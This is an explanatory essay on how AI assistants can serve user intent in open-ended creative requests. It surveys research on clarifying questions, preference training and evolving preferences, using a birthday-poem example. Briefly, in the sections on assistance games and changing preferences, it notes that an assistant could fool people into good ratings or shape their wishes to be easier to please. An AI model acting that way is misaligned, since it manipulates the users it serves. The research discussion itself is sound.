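# How AI assistants should serve a user's intent in creative work that has no correct answer

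## Creative requests that many different answers would satisfy

A creative request to an AI assistant rarely has one right answer. For example, "write a short poem for my mother's seventieth birthday" specifies the form, the occasion, the recipient and, roughly, the length. It leaves open whether the poem should be comic or tender, whether it should rhyme or include private memories, and whether someone will read it aloud or print it on a card. Thousands of poems would fit the request, but the user would be glad of some, indifferent to many and embarrassed by a few.

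Her intent is the purpose, content and style she wants the poem to have, and the effect she wants it to have on her mother and the guests, whether or not she has said so. Her request is underspecified, meaning that it leaves open choices that affect whether the poem will satisfy her. The same goes for requests for stories, pictures, songs, videos and logos.

Estimates of how common such requests are vary a lot with the sample. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) found that practical guidance, information-seeking and writing made up nearly 80% of conversations. Writing accounted for about 28%, but more than half of that was editing, critiquing or translating text the person already had, so requests for new poems and stories are much rarer. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that multimedia is the fastest-growing use of individual ChatGPT accounts,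 at 7.8% of messages worldwide and more than 10% in Brazil and Colombia, though that category includes analysing and finding images as well as making them.

*AI Fiction in the Wild* (Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh, 2026) examined 573,453 English conversations from WildChat, a collection of chats that users of a free chatbot agreed to release between April 2023 and May 2024. About 34% involved a request for fiction, but a few very heavy users made most of those requests. When the researchers counted only one conversation per user, the share fell to 7.1%. Most creative writing with AI seems to be for pleasure. Anthropic (2026) classified more than 80% of the Claude conversations that produced creative writing as personal and 13% as work. The personal conversations were mainly fanfiction, worldbuilding and poetry.

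### Two readings, a missing detail, or a free choice

A request is ambiguous when its words have more than one reading. "A poem for my mother" could mean a poem addressed to her or one for her to read to her guests. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) distinguishes this from underspecification, where the problem is clear but the person has left out something needed to solve it. Ambiguity tends to be noticeable because the words support both readings, but nothing in the wording marks a missing detail, so a model can assume one and answer confidently.

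Suppose the mother lost her husband last spring, and the daughter would hate a poem that joked about growing old together, but she doesn't mention this in her request. She also doesn't say whether the poem should have three stanzas or four, but she doesn't mind which. The number of stanzas is a matter of latitude, meaning a choice she is content to leave to the assistant. Much of the difficulty of the subject is that the assistant can't tell from her message which omission matters.

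Ram, Kumaran and colleagues (2026) made the same distinction in *How Systems Treat Intent*, a review of 198 papers on interactive AI systems. They call a gap "underconstrained" when any reasonable choice would do, and "underexpressed" when the person has an answer in mind and hasn't conveyed it. They also describe "indeterminate" gaps, where the person cares about the choice but has no answer yet. For example, a daughter might not be able to say whether she wants comic or tender until she has read one of each. The review sorts systems by what their designs assume about users, because you can't tell from a paper describing a system what its users were thinking. It is therefore good evidence of designers' assumptions, but it doesn't show how often each kind of gap occurs.

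People often leave details out of a creative request because spelling them out isn't worth the trouble. *When to Ask a Question* (Park, Donahue and Raghavan, 2026) uses the example of a prompt for a photorealistic robot relaxing under a tree. The person may have a weak preference about the kind of tree or the colour of the robot, but typing out every such preference would take more time than the better picture is worth. Some preferences are also hard to put into words, or don't occur to the person until a draft violates them.

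Creative requests vary widely in how much detail they give. In *ToMigo*, Hegemann, Wen and colleagues (2026) asked 100 online workers to imagine commissioning a designer for a birthday invitation, upload three images as inspiration, and explain how the designer should use each one. Some wrote full paragraphs with reasons, while others wrote a single word, such as "colors". These were paid participants imagining a party, so people making a real request might try harder. Gupta and colleagues found that WildChat's fiction users often wrote long, specific prompts. One user asked more than thirty times for versions of a story about a news editor named Meredith Lexington. Within an hour of one version, the user had made the scarf she buys at a market magical and asked for dialogue. Even that prompt left the narrator, the tone and nearly every sentence to the model.

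When a task has a checkable answer, the effect of an omission can be measured. In *Automatically Evolving Prompt Guidelines for Task-Specific Optimization* (2026), fully specified prompts beat underspecified ones by 10.9 to 95.3 percentage points in tests of mathematics, medical questions and coding. No such test shows what a birthday poem loses by leaving out the one memory that mattered. The daughter's request also lacks part of the goal itself, whereas the underspecified requests in *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* make the person's goal plain but lack facts about the case, such as a patient's history.

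Models often fail to notice that a request leaves something out, even when facts are at stake. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) tested research agents, which search for sources and write up an answer. For every agent, the most common response to an underspecified query was to proceed with no sign of noticing that anything was missing. When agents did acknowledge a gap, they usually made an assumption rather than asking. There is no obvious reason to expect models to notice gaps more often in a request for a poem, where a wrong guess can still produce a good poem.

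How much a person leaves to the assistant also depends on the task and the product. Anthropic rated conversations from 1 to 5 for how much Claude decided by itself. Calculations and translations scored near the bottom, while websites, games and presentations, which involve many choices, scored near the top. The median chat that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds. In Claude Code, which is built for delegating longer jobs, the median session that produced one contained a single human prompt.

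### What fills the gaps

The assistant has to choose a rhyme and tone to write the poem. Several influences determine that choice, and the earliest act long before the daughter types anything.

The earliest is the training data, a large body of text from which a language model learns to predict what comes next. If most of the birthday verse in that text rhymes, the model is more likely to answer a request for birthday verse with a rhyming poem, and the daughter will probably get rhyme without having asked for it. Park and colleagues compare the process to decompression, in which the model expands a person's short description by guessing the rest. The guesses can be very good. A flag next to the Statue of Liberty is presumably American, and one next to the Eiffel Tower French. But the guesses lean towards what most people want, so they are less likely to suit someone with unusual tastes.

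Preference training comes next. Developers show people pairs of outputs for the same request, record which one each person prefers, and adjust the model towards the preferred kind. They can't collect a human verdict on everything the model might write, so they first train a second model, the reward model, to predict the verdicts. It gives each output a score. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the standard way to connect scores to choices, the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians devised in 1952 for paired comparisons. If outputs A and B have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, then

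$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference in scores. If the scores are equal, the predicted chance that a judge prefers A is 50%. It rises to about 73% if A leads by one point and about 88% if A leads by two. Adding ten to every score would not change these predictions, because the differences would stay the same. Training the reward model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) describes the same procedure for diffusion models, a common kind of image generator.

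The developer then adjusts the original model to earn higher scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) gives the exact solution to this trade-off. The new probability of an output is proportional to its old probability multiplied by $e^{r/\tau}$, where $r$ is its score and $\tau$ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose three in five judges prefer birthday poems that rhyme, and the original model rhymes half the time. With $\tau$ at 1, the trained model rhymes 60% of the time. With $\tau$ at 0.1, it rhymes 98% of the time, even though two in five judges prefer poems that don't rhyme.

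The formula has no term for who is choosing. This matters little when one answer is right and the other wrong, but it matters a great deal for poems. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that two reasonable judges may disagree, and that their verdicts also depend on their instructions, their culture and the time they had. A single score per poem can only be a blend of verdicts, probably from judges who did not include the daughter.

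Reward models may not even capture the blend very well. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) tested them on 1,800 pairs of creative texts matched for correctness and length. For each pair, at least two of three trained annotators had agreed on which text was better. Standard reward models picked that text 52.7% of the time on average, barely above chance, though such models reach 95% on a benchmark of safety, factual accuracy and instruction-following. The test included only four standard models, one of them built to grade mathematics, so the average probably understates how well a purpose-built model could do. A reward model that writes out its reasoning before scoring reached 81.8% on the English pairs. Two others of that design scored between 50% and 63%.

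The developer has usually given the assistant standing instructions before the daughter's message arrives. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) includes a sample instruction that tells the model to separate prompts with a single correct answer from prompts with many acceptable answers, and to treat each of the latter as an independent random draw over plausible options. When in doubt, the model is to assume that the choice is open. This seems sensible for "name a fruit", but for the birthday poem it would mean treating everything the daughter left out as open, including whether to joke about old age.

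Park and colleagues note that chatbot providers have begun to store user data, or to connect to outside sources, because a model that knows nothing about the user has little to guide its answer. If the daughter complained last Christmas about greeting-card rhymes, an assistant with a record of the complaint could avoid them now. But it could also apply her taste in work emails to a poem, where that taste is irrelevant.

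Image tools may also have a language model rewrite the request as a longer, more explicit prompt before the image model draws anything. *What Users Leave Unsaid* (2026) includes similar instructions for rewriting questions, in which the model is asked to add essential context without broadening or narrowing the scope.

That rule is hard to keep with pictures, because a prompt rewriter that turns "a tree" into "an old oak in autumn" has made a creative choice for the person, usually without showing them.

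The last influence on which answer a user gets is chance. A language model writes text piece by piece, drawing each piece from candidates with different probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how often it picks the less likely ones. The same request can therefore produce a different poem each time, but the poems may all be of the same kind. In *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026), models wrote ten programs for each of a set of underspecified coding tasks. On 50.3% to 73.0% of the tasks, depending on the model and the benchmark, all ten programs did the same thing, although the description allowed for more than one behavior. Poems may well vary more than programs, but a daughter who presses "regenerate" could still easily get ten tender rhyming poems and never learn that a comic one was possible.

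### Four views of the assistant's job

AI researchers and developers disagree about what the assistant should do with the choices the daughter left open. One view is that she already wants a certain kind of poem, and the assistant should find out which. Another is that she may not know yet, and the assistant should help her work it out through successive drafts. Some think the assistant should use its own judgement and offer ideas she didn't ask for, as a poet working on commission would. Others think it should leave the creative decisions to her and help her carry them out.

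The disagreement affects the assistant's first reply. Asking the daughter about tone is useful if she already knows what she wants, but less useful if she needs to see two drafts before she can decide. Ram and colleagues point out that the same follow-up question can either find out a preference or help the user form one, so a designer can't tell from the interface alone which of these a system is doing. If an assistant could learn her taste from her earlier choices, it would need to ask fewer questions, but it might also hold her to a taste she wanted to leave behind.

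The case for letting the assistant contribute depends partly on where its default style comes from, meaning how it writes when the request doesn't call for a particular style. To a daughter who asks for a poem, rhyme that the assistant chose deliberately is worth more than rhyme it uses out of habit from its training data. Success is also hard to measure, because the poem she likes at the end may not be the one she had in mind at the start, and a critic might prefer a third. When she has expressed no preference, someone still has to decide whether the daughter, the assistant, or the company that trained it should settle the matter.

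## The view that intent is a target to be found

On this view, the daughter's wishes are facts the assistant doesn't have yet, like her mother's name. Even before she typed anything, some poems would have pleased her and others would have upset her. The assistant should learn enough about her wishes to write a poem she will be glad of, while taking as little of her time as it can.

The best argument for this view is that only she knows some of what the poem needs. A more capable model would write better verse, but she would still have to tell it that her mother was widowed last spring. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) make the same argument in *Value of Information* about a request to book a flight to London. However good the model is, the traveller's budget and tolerance for layovers have to come from outside it.

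The view also explains why the assistant should leave some questions unasked. Answering a question takes the daughter some effort, so the assistant should ask only if her answer could lead to a poem she likes enough more to justify that effort. She doesn't mind whether the poem has three stanzas or four, so asking about stanzas isn't worthwhile, and the view needs no separate rule to give the assistant latitude over such details.

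### Weighing a question against its cost

In the late 1990s, researchers disagreed about whether software should act on users' behalf or give them better tools for acting themselves. Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), proposed combining the two and set out twelve principles for doing so. Two of these were that a system should consider its uncertainty about the user's goals, and that it should use dialogue to resolve the important uncertainties, while taking into account that asking might bother the user needlessly.

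Horvitz's example was LookOut, a Microsoft program that read a user's incoming email and offered to open the calendar or draft an appointment. A classifier trained on about 1,000 messages estimated the probability $p$ that the user wanted this help. LookOut then chose the one of three options with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of an option's possible results, weighted by their probabilities.

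Suppose that opening the calendar is worth 1 to a user who wants it and 0 to one who doesn't, that doing nothing is worth the reverse, and that asking is worth 0.8 either way. If the probability that the user wants the calendar is $p$, acting is worth $p$ on average and doing nothing is worth $1-p$. LookOut should do nothing if $p$ is below 20%, ask if it is between 20% and 80%, and act if it is above 80%. These thresholds depend on the circumstances. An unwanted window is more annoying to someone absorbed in other work, so the program should be surer before opening one. When LookOut couldn't work out the date of a meeting, it showed the whole week, because Horvitz thought it better to do less and get it right.

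LookOut had to guess a single yes-or-no goal, whereas writing a poem involves many choices. *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* (Boutilier, 2002) deals with whole series of questions. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, models step-by-step decisions when part of the situation is hidden. Here the hidden part is the user's utility function, which gives each possible outcome a value between 0 and 1. The system starts with a probability for each function the user might have and revises those probabilities after every answer. Each question carries a penalty, which partly reflects the mental effort of answering it.

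Boutilier showed that judging questions one at a time can miss the value of asking them together. Suppose the assistant can write a safe, general poem worth 0.7, or a poem about a family memory. The memory poem is worth 1 if both the memory and the tone are right, and nothing if either is wrong. There are two possible memories and two possible tones, with all four combinations equally likely. Without asking, the assistant has a one in four chance of getting the memory poem right, so that poem is worth 0.25. An answer to one question raises that to 0.5, which is still below 0.7. The assistant would write the safe poem whatever the user answered, so neither question seems worth asking on its own. But with both answers the memory poem is worth 1, and if each question reduces the value by 0.1, asking both leaves 0.8, which is more than the safe poem is worth.

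Boutilier's system could plan for this and allowed for mistaken answers, but it did not allow for a change of mind. Boutilier wrote that the underlying utility function "never changes".

### Assistance games

In Horvitz's and Boutilier's work, the user does little except answer questions. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a game in which the person also has reason to teach. A human and a robot act in the same world and receive the same reward, which depends on a parameter, $\theta$, that only the human can see. Because they share the reward, both gain if the robot learns what the human wants, which gives her a reason to help it learn. Later researchers call games of this kind assistance games.

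In one of their examples, a human values a paperclip at $\theta$ and a staple at $1-\theta$. She goes first and can make two items. The robot watches her and can then make 50 of each or 90 of one kind. Suppose $\theta$ is 0.49, so she very slightly prefers staples. If she thinks only of her own turn, she makes two staples, worth 1.02. If the robot takes that as a strong preference and makes 90 staples, they are worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each instead, her items are worth only 1.00, but the robot can infer that she is nearly indifferent and make 50 of each, worth 50. She gives up 0.02 on her own turn and gains 4.1 on the robot's. The daughter does something similar if she spends a minute pasting in a poem she can't stand and explaining why in a note.

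In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) contrast this with preference training, which usually rewards a single reply for being rated highly and so discourages questions. The reward in an assistance game depends on what the person really wanted, so an assistant gains nothing by fooling her into a good rating. The researchers trained an assistant to help people build houses in the video game Minecraft, with more than $10^{400}$ possible houses. When the assistant built the walls too high and the player removed one block, it worked out the right height and removed the other extra blocks. Players needed significantly fewer actions with its help than alone. They rated its helpfulness 3.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.0 for an expert human helper and 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate one.

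That is good evidence that a machine can infer a complicated goal from what someone does. But the researchers supplied the goal, and each participant built the same house five times in a row. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had likewise defined $\theta$ as "static". Neither setup covers a player who stacks blocks to see what she likes.

### The value of a question about a poem

The most direct application to creative work is by Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*. They use image generation, where a person might ask for a family having breakfast and leave out nearly everything else. They define the value of asking a question as

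$$V(a \mid h) = \mathbb{E}_{o \mid h,a}\Big[\max_{y}\, \mathbb{E}[U_u(y) \mid h,a,o]\Big] - \max_{y}\, \mathbb{E}[U_u(y) \mid h]$$

Here $u$ is the user, $y$ is a possible result, such as a finished poem, and $U_u(y)$ is how much that result is worth to that user. The conversation so far is $h$, the question under consideration is $a$, and the answer is $o$. $\mathbb{E}$ is an average weighted by probability, the vertical bar means "given", and $\max_y$ means picking the result with the highest expected worth.

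The last term is therefore the expected worth of the best poem the assistant could write now. The term before it is the expected worth of the best poem it could write after hearing the answer. Since the assistant doesn't know what the answer will be, the outer average, $\mathbb{E}_{o \mid h,a}$, runs over all the answers the daughter might give. The difference between the two terms is the question's worth, before subtracting the trouble of answering it.

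Suppose the only open choice is between comic and tender. A poem in the tone she wants scores 1, a poem in the other tone scores 0.4, and asking her a question subtracts 0.1. If the two tones are equally likely, writing at once has an expected score of $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.7$. Asking first raises the poem's score to 1, a gain of 0.3, which is well above the 0.1 subtracted for the question. If tender is 90% likely, writing a tender poem at once has an expected score of $0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 0.4 = 0.94$. Asking would then gain only 0.06, which is less than 0.1, so the assistant should just write the poem. With these values, the assistant should ask only when it is less than about 83% sure of the tone.

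That threshold depends on how bad a mistake would be. Suppose the odds still favour a tender tone by 90 to 10, but the wrong tone would hurt a recent widow in front of her guests and so scores −1. Writing at once is now worth 0.8, and asking first gains 0.2, which makes the question worth asking again. An assistant that asks whenever its confidence drops below a fixed level would treat both cases the same way.

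Dong and colleagues compared this kind of confidence threshold with a rule based on the value of information. Under their rule, the assistant keeps asking the most valuable question until no question's value exceeds a fixed penalty for asking. The tasks were a guessing game, medical diagnosis, choosing flights and online shopping. The rule matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

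None of those tasks was creative, and the researchers could assign a value to success. They set a correct diagnosis at ten times the value of correctly guessing an animal. A writing assistant is given no such value for a poem in the wrong tone. The odds are also uncertain, because in this method a language model estimates them itself. The arithmetic is sound, but most of the numbers in it would be guesses if the task were a poem.

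### Splitting a poem into details

To train an assistant, Pranav M R and colleagues needed a way to compute $U_u(y)$. They started from very detailed written descriptions of photographs. A language model split each description into $m$ separate details and gave each detail a weight, $w_i$, between 0 and 1, for how much it was likely to matter. Each detail also had a yes-or-no check, $\chi_i$, such as "Is the car red?", which equals 1 if the result passes and 0 if it fails. The utility of a result is the combined weight of the details it gets right, divided by the combined weight of all the details:

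$$U_u(y) = \frac{w_1\chi_1(y) + w_2\chi_2(y) + \dots + w_m\chi_m(y)}{w_1 + w_2 + \dots + w_m}$$

Suppose the daughter wants a tender tone (weight 1), a mention of her mother's garden (0.6), rhyme (0.3) and three stanzas (0.1). A tender, rhyming poem in three stanzas that leaves out the garden scores 1.4 out of a possible 2, or 0.7.

The researchers then hid some of the details and had a language model turn the rest into an ordinary short request. The assistant questioned a simulated user, another language model that could see the full description but was told to answer only what the assistant asked. The reward was the share of the hidden details that appeared in the assistant's final description. Because the reward came at the end of the conversation, training could reward an early question for making a later one useful, which addresses Boutilier's problem. The trained assistant later helped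 real people match a reference photograph more closely while asking fewer questions.

This is a practical way to turn a vague aim into something a computer can optimise. It works less well for poems, because a poem could pass every check and still be dull, and because the details of a poem affect one another. Suppose the daughter would love a comic poem that rhymes or a tender one that doesn't, and would dislike the other two combinations. No set of weights can represent those preferences if the scores for details are added together, because the two poems she'd love must have the same combined total as the two she'd dislike. Each pair contains one comic poem, one tender, one rhyming and one unrhymed. A single check could cover tone and rhyme together, but then they would no longer be separate details.

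The weights are another weak point. The researchers trained with equal weights after finding that weighted and unweighted scores were almost perfectly correlated. That may be fine for a photograph with dozens of minor features, but in the birthday poem one joke about growing old together could matter more than everything else. People also differ in what they care about. Hahn, Zeng and colleagues (2024) gave each element of a picture an importance score in an earlier image assistant, described in *Proactive Agents for Multi-Turn Text-to-Image Generation Under Uncertainty*, but acknowledged that they had ignored such differences. Pranav M R and colleagues accept that their measures can't establish how much each recovered detail is worth, or whether a higher score means a more satisfied user.

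These are problems with the list of details, not with the value-of-information formula, which would work with any measure of how much she values a poem. But an assistant that can't use the list needs another measure, and nobody has one for poems that is as convenient.

### Whether the person can answer

In the example, the daughter's answer settled which tone was right. Real answers are less reliable, and Boutilier notes that people find it very difficult to assess their own utilities. The formula can account for some of this. Suppose the two tones are equally likely and her answer is right 80% of the time. Following it gives a poem worth 0.88 on average, a gain of 0.18, so the question is still worth asking. It is no longer worth asking if her answer is right less than two-thirds of the time.

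That calculation treats her mistakes as random. *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction* (Wilson, Lisle and colleagues, 1993) suggests that questions can also push people in a particular direction. In the experiment, participants evaluated two types of poster and chose one to take home. Those told to think about their reasons chose a different type from the others, and three weeks later they were less satisfied with it. They seem to have focused on qualities that were easy to put into words. If an assistant asked the daughter to explain what she wanted, she might talk about rhyme because it is easy to name, even if what she cares about is whether the poem sounds like her family.

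"Comic or tender?" asks for a preference without asking for reasons, so the poster result may not apply to it. The result is still a reason to avoid long interviews. *Toward AI Assistants That Let Designers Design* (De Peuter, Oulasvirta and Kaski, 2021) gives another reason, which is that it can take hundreds of questions to establish a goal of any complexity.

### Wishes that change along the way

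The most serious objection is that there may be no target until the work is under way. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoverLLM*, point out that asking someone what tone she wants fails if she doesn't know. The experiment by Pranav M R and colleagues can't answer this objection because its participants had a photograph in front of them throughout, which the researchers call a "stable target". They write that real delegation may involve preferences that are uncertain or still changing, variation that the person would tolerate, and decisions that she wants the assistant to make. They say they would need further experiments to extend their conclusions to such cases.

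Defenders of the view can reply that the assistant doesn't have to work out the target in one attempt. In the formula, $h$ is the whole conversation so far, so the assistant can redo the calculation after each draft and each reaction. And $a$ doesn't have to be a question, because the assistant could show the daughter two opening lines and treat her choice as the answer.

De Peuter and colleagues proposed an assistant of this kind for designers, whose goals they expect to change during the work. It suggests one change at a time, observes what the designer does, and revises its estimate of what the designer wants. In a test on planning a day trip, simulated designers produced better trips, and improved them faster, with its suggestions than without. However, the researchers drew the simulated designers from a set of models the assistant already had, so the test was much easier than working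 with a person whose taste is developing.

*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) models how to help someone who is still learning what she likes. A person faces a row of slot machines with unknown payouts. She suggests which one to play, a robot makes the final choice, and only she sees the payout. The paper proves that the robot can help if she most often suggests the machine that has paid best so far. But a robot that assumes she already knows what she likes, and plays her most frequent suggestion, can get permanently stuck on a worse machine. Similarly, if the daughter quite likes a first tender draft and asks for another, an assistant that takes this as her settled taste may never show her a comic one.

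This result lets the view cover people who don't yet know what they want, because the payouts in the model are fixed even though the person has to discover them. Kim and colleagues make a similar assumption. Their simulated user discovers her wishes gradually, but they fix the full set in advance, and she never drops one she has discovered. They acknowledge that some real users may form their wishes entirely through the exchange, which gives the assistant more influence over those wishes.

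If the assistant's drafts change what the daughter wants, the formula becomes ambiguous, because $U_u$ could stand for her wishes before the conversation or after it. An assistant that aims to satisfy her later wishes can do well by making her easier to please, while one that sticks to her original wishes may hold her to an idea she would have outgrown. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) compares eight ways of defining success when preferences change, and finds that each one either encourages influence people wouldn't want or is too cautious to be practical.

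One response is to treat a change of mind as learning, so that the later wishes count as better informed. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) accepts this as a partial solution, but notes that some changes come from drift or choice and leave a person no better informed. A daughter who asked for a funny poem and ended up happy with a tender one may have found out what she wanted all along, or she may have got used to what the assistant kept writing. If she likes the final poem equally well in both cases, a score based on her later wishes will be the same.

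## The view that intent forms while the work is made

Perhaps the daughter hasn't fully decided what she wants. She knows that her mother is turning seventy, that her father died last spring, and that she wants to mark the day somehow. On this view, the rest of her intent forms as she reads and reacts to drafts. The assistant should expect her wishes to change and shouldn't treat her first message as a specification.

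### Finding out by making

The idea is older than AI. In *The Principles of Art* (1938), the philosopher R. G. Collingwood separated art from craft partly by what the maker knows at the start. In his account, a joiner must know the exact measurements of a table before making it, not just a rough range of sizes. But a poet may make up lines on a walk and alter them until they please him, without following a plan, and a sculptor playing with clay may find it turning into a little dancing man.

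Collingwood thought this happens because art expresses emotion, and people don't know what their emotion is until they have expressed it. At first they feel only a disturbance they can't identify. Naming the emotion isn't enough, because "I am angry" puts the feeling in a class with every other anger, while expression brings out what is peculiar to this one. Collingwood concluded that an artist, as an artist, can't set out to write a comedy or a tragedy, since that would require knowing the emotion in advance. By the same reasoning, "comic or tender?" is a poor first question for the daughter, because she would be choosing a label for a feeling she hadn't worked out yet.

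The argument covers only part of her poem. Collingwood counted work that aims to produce a chosen emotion in an audience as craft, so if she mainly wants the guests to laugh, she does have a goal in mind. He also accepted that planned works can be art, and that the greatest art may always involve planning. On his account, the emotion exists before she expresses it, so there is something to discover, though an interview won't uncover it. *Artistic Expression as Interpretation* criticises him on this point, arguing that artists interpret their first emotions in ways that may go far beyond them. If so, the finished poem could express something that wasn't there when she started.

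Schön, in *The Reflective Practitioner* (1983), reached a similar view of architecture without relying on emotion. A building involves more variables than a designer can track, so each change has consequences nobody intended. Schön compared this to a conversation in which the situation "talks back" and the designer responds.

His main example is a review of about twenty minutes between an architecture student, Petra, and her teacher, Quist. Petra was designing an elementary school for an uneven slope and couldn't make the building fit the contours. Quist drew over her sketch, taking a regular geometry from her three L-shaped classrooms and stepping them down the hill. Each step was about five feet high, roughly the height of the tallest child, and Quist saw that the gaps could become nooks, which Petra hadn't asked for. Petra had treated the gallery as a passageway, but Quist called it "in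 a very minor way" the major thing. Quist advised her to begin with some discipline, even an arbitrary one, because she could always break it open later. Petra's position resembles the daughter's, because someone else did the drawing and she changed her mind by watching.

*Creativity in the design process* (Dorst and Cross, 2001) provides experimental evidence for this view. Nine experienced industrial designers each had two and a half hours to design a litter system for a Dutch train while thinking aloud on camera. All nine interpreted the brief differently, and they kept adjusting it to suit their ideas and the time they had. One considered replacing the bins with a hole in the floor, asked how the train's toilets worked, and was shocked to learn that they emptied onto the rails. He made changing that a goal as well. Five judges gave his design the highest average mark for creativity and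 the second highest overall.

Dorst and Cross concluded that creative designers develop the problem and the solution together, a pattern called co-evolution. *Collaborative Problem-solution Co-evolution in Creative Design* (2013) reports that co-evolution occurs regularly in team design, is often begun by the team leader, and is associated with expressions of uncertainty. These studies may agree less than they appear to, because *The Evolution of "Co-evolution" (Part I)*, a review of this literature, found that researchers use the term for several distinct concepts.

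### Preferences that depend on the method of asking

Psychologists who study decisions have a more general reason to doubt that people's wishes already exist before anyone asks about them. Slovic (1995) argued in *The construction of preference* that people often construct a preference when asked for it. The evidence comes from pairs of methods that should give the same answer but don't. Lichtenstein and Slovic's later book, *The Construction of Preference*, uses choosing and pricing as an example. In the classic version, many people choose a bet with a good chance of a small prize over one with a small chance of a large prize, but then put a higher price on the bet they turned down. Slovic asked in what sense preferences exist if their order depends on the procedure used to elicit them.

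Slovic's claim that preferences are often constructed is awkward for the value-of-information formula, which assumes that each possible poem has some worth to the daughter and that her answers are evidence of it. Suppose she picks the comic opening when she sees two side by side, but scores the tender one higher when she rates each out of ten. The assistant then has two conflicting rankings and no obvious reason to treat either as her real preference. But Slovic's claim leaves room for some preferences to be stable. The daughter, for example, would hate a joke about growing old together however anyone asked her.

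### Three drafts of the birthday poem

Suppose the daughter writes down what she wants before she starts, with the same weights as earlier: a tender tone (1), her mother's garden (0.6), rhyme (0.3) and three stanzas (0.1). The assistant sees only her short request.

The first draft includes everything on the list except the garden, so it scores 0.7. It calls her mother patient and generous, and to her it sounds like the readings at her father's funeral. She hadn't thought of tenderness as a risk. She explains this, rules out jokes about couples growing old, and asks for something funny about the garden.

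The second draft is a comic rhyme, again in three stanzas, in which her mother tells off the tomato plants. It scores 0.5. She laughs, and then remembers that the tomatoes were her father's, and that her mother took over tending them the summer after he died. She now wants a poem about those tomatoes rather than a funny poem about gardening.

The third draft has two plain, unrhymed stanzas about her mother learning to look after them. It scores 0.3, because the garden is the only item left from the list. She likes it best of the three, but it seems too private to read to a room full of guests, so she decides to print it inside the card instead.

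She likes each draft more than the last, but the score keeps falling. An assistant that could have read the list and followed it would have added a verse about the garden to the first draft and stopped there.

Someone who thinks intent is a target could reply that the list described it badly. On this view, the drafts led her towards her real target, the poem she would have chosen if she could have read every possible poem. That explains the first change well, since she would surely have disliked a funeral tone all along, but it explains the second less well. If the comic draft had been about her mother's driving, she might have remembered the drives to the hospital and been equally pleased with a poem about those. If where she ends up depends on which drafts she happens to read, there may be no single poem that she wanted from the start.

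This means an early draft is useful if it gives her something to react to, even if she rejects most of it. One odd, definite detail about tomatoes helped her more than three stanzas of competent praise. The assistant also shouldn't treat a change of mind as an error to correct. When she asks for a funny poem after seeing a tender one, it should write a funny poem rather than a compromise between the two. But it shouldn't discard everything she said earlier. She never withdrew her rule about jokes on growing old together, so the third draft still has to follow it.

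### Tools for people whose aims are unsettled

Some recent tools start from this view. *Intent Elicitation in Mixed-Initiative Co-Creativity* (Kreminski and Chung, 2024) describes Patchwork, a shared canvas on which groups invent a fictional world with help from AI. Early versions mostly waited for instructions, but in informal testing, users rarely arrived with a worked-out idea of their world and often responded best when the program drew ideas out of them. The developers therefore had a language model ask about things nobody had decided, such as why the first battle of the "Cold Emu War" took place on a volcano. Users can answer a question, delete it, or have the model answer it.

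A user who explains the volcano may be inventing the explanation on the spot. Kreminski and Chung call this the "co-construction" of intent. They also describe users who fixate on one narrow way of reaching a broader goal. If the daughter kept adjusting the rhymes in a poem about the wrong subject, an assistant that inferred her wishes from her edits would also keep working on the rhymes instead of the subject.

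For *PaintCopilot*, Wen, Wang and colleagues (2026) first interviewed four artists for 15 to 20 minutes each about how they had made a recent work, from the first mark to the last. Some had started from a reference image and others from an emotion or a loose concept. They said they settled composition, colour and detail as they painted, and sometimes changed direction because of what had appeared on the canvas. One kept early sketches abstract to avoid committing too soon.

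The researchers then built a painting program that predicts what a picture will become and updates the prediction after every stroke. It can also add strokes, which the artist can interrupt or paint over. When it mistook one artist's landscape for a portrait, the artist kept adding landscape details until the prediction changed. The mistake isn't surprising, because the model was trained on 3,000 portraits. A computer had generated the strokes for each portrait by working towards the finished picture, so the training data contained no examples of a painter changing direction halfway.

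Ten artists used the program for two weeks and, on average, rated its alignment with their intended direction at 3.8 out of 7. Several liked it while they were exploring but found that it got in the way once they knew what they wanted. One found that it suited thickly layered painting, where colours and forms keep shifting, better than anime-style drawing, which needs exact contours. The same person can therefore want suggestions at first and, later the same day, want an assistant that does as it is told. She will be annoyed if it keeps treating her aims as open.

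An artist's aims can stay unsettled even when the artwork is complete. *Mylar* (Chier, Almeda and Hartmann, 2026) describes a tool that generates several provisional portfolio websites from one artist's existing work. Twelve artists tried it, and seeing their work in different arrangements clarified some of their intentions and unsettled others. The researchers want such tools to help people understand and shape their intentions, ideally without replacing them or making everyone's alike.

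### Describing music before hearing it

Music looks like a good case for this view, because few people can specify a piece in musical terms. *Decomposing the Associative Chain* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 194 people in preparation for a study of making music with AI. Most described their idea for a piece through stories, emotions or scenes, such as "A whale falls and all things flourish," and few mentioned tempo or harmony. The researchers also interviewed 17 artists who work on commission. They said clients often didn't clearly understand their own intent, and most described clarifying it during the work.

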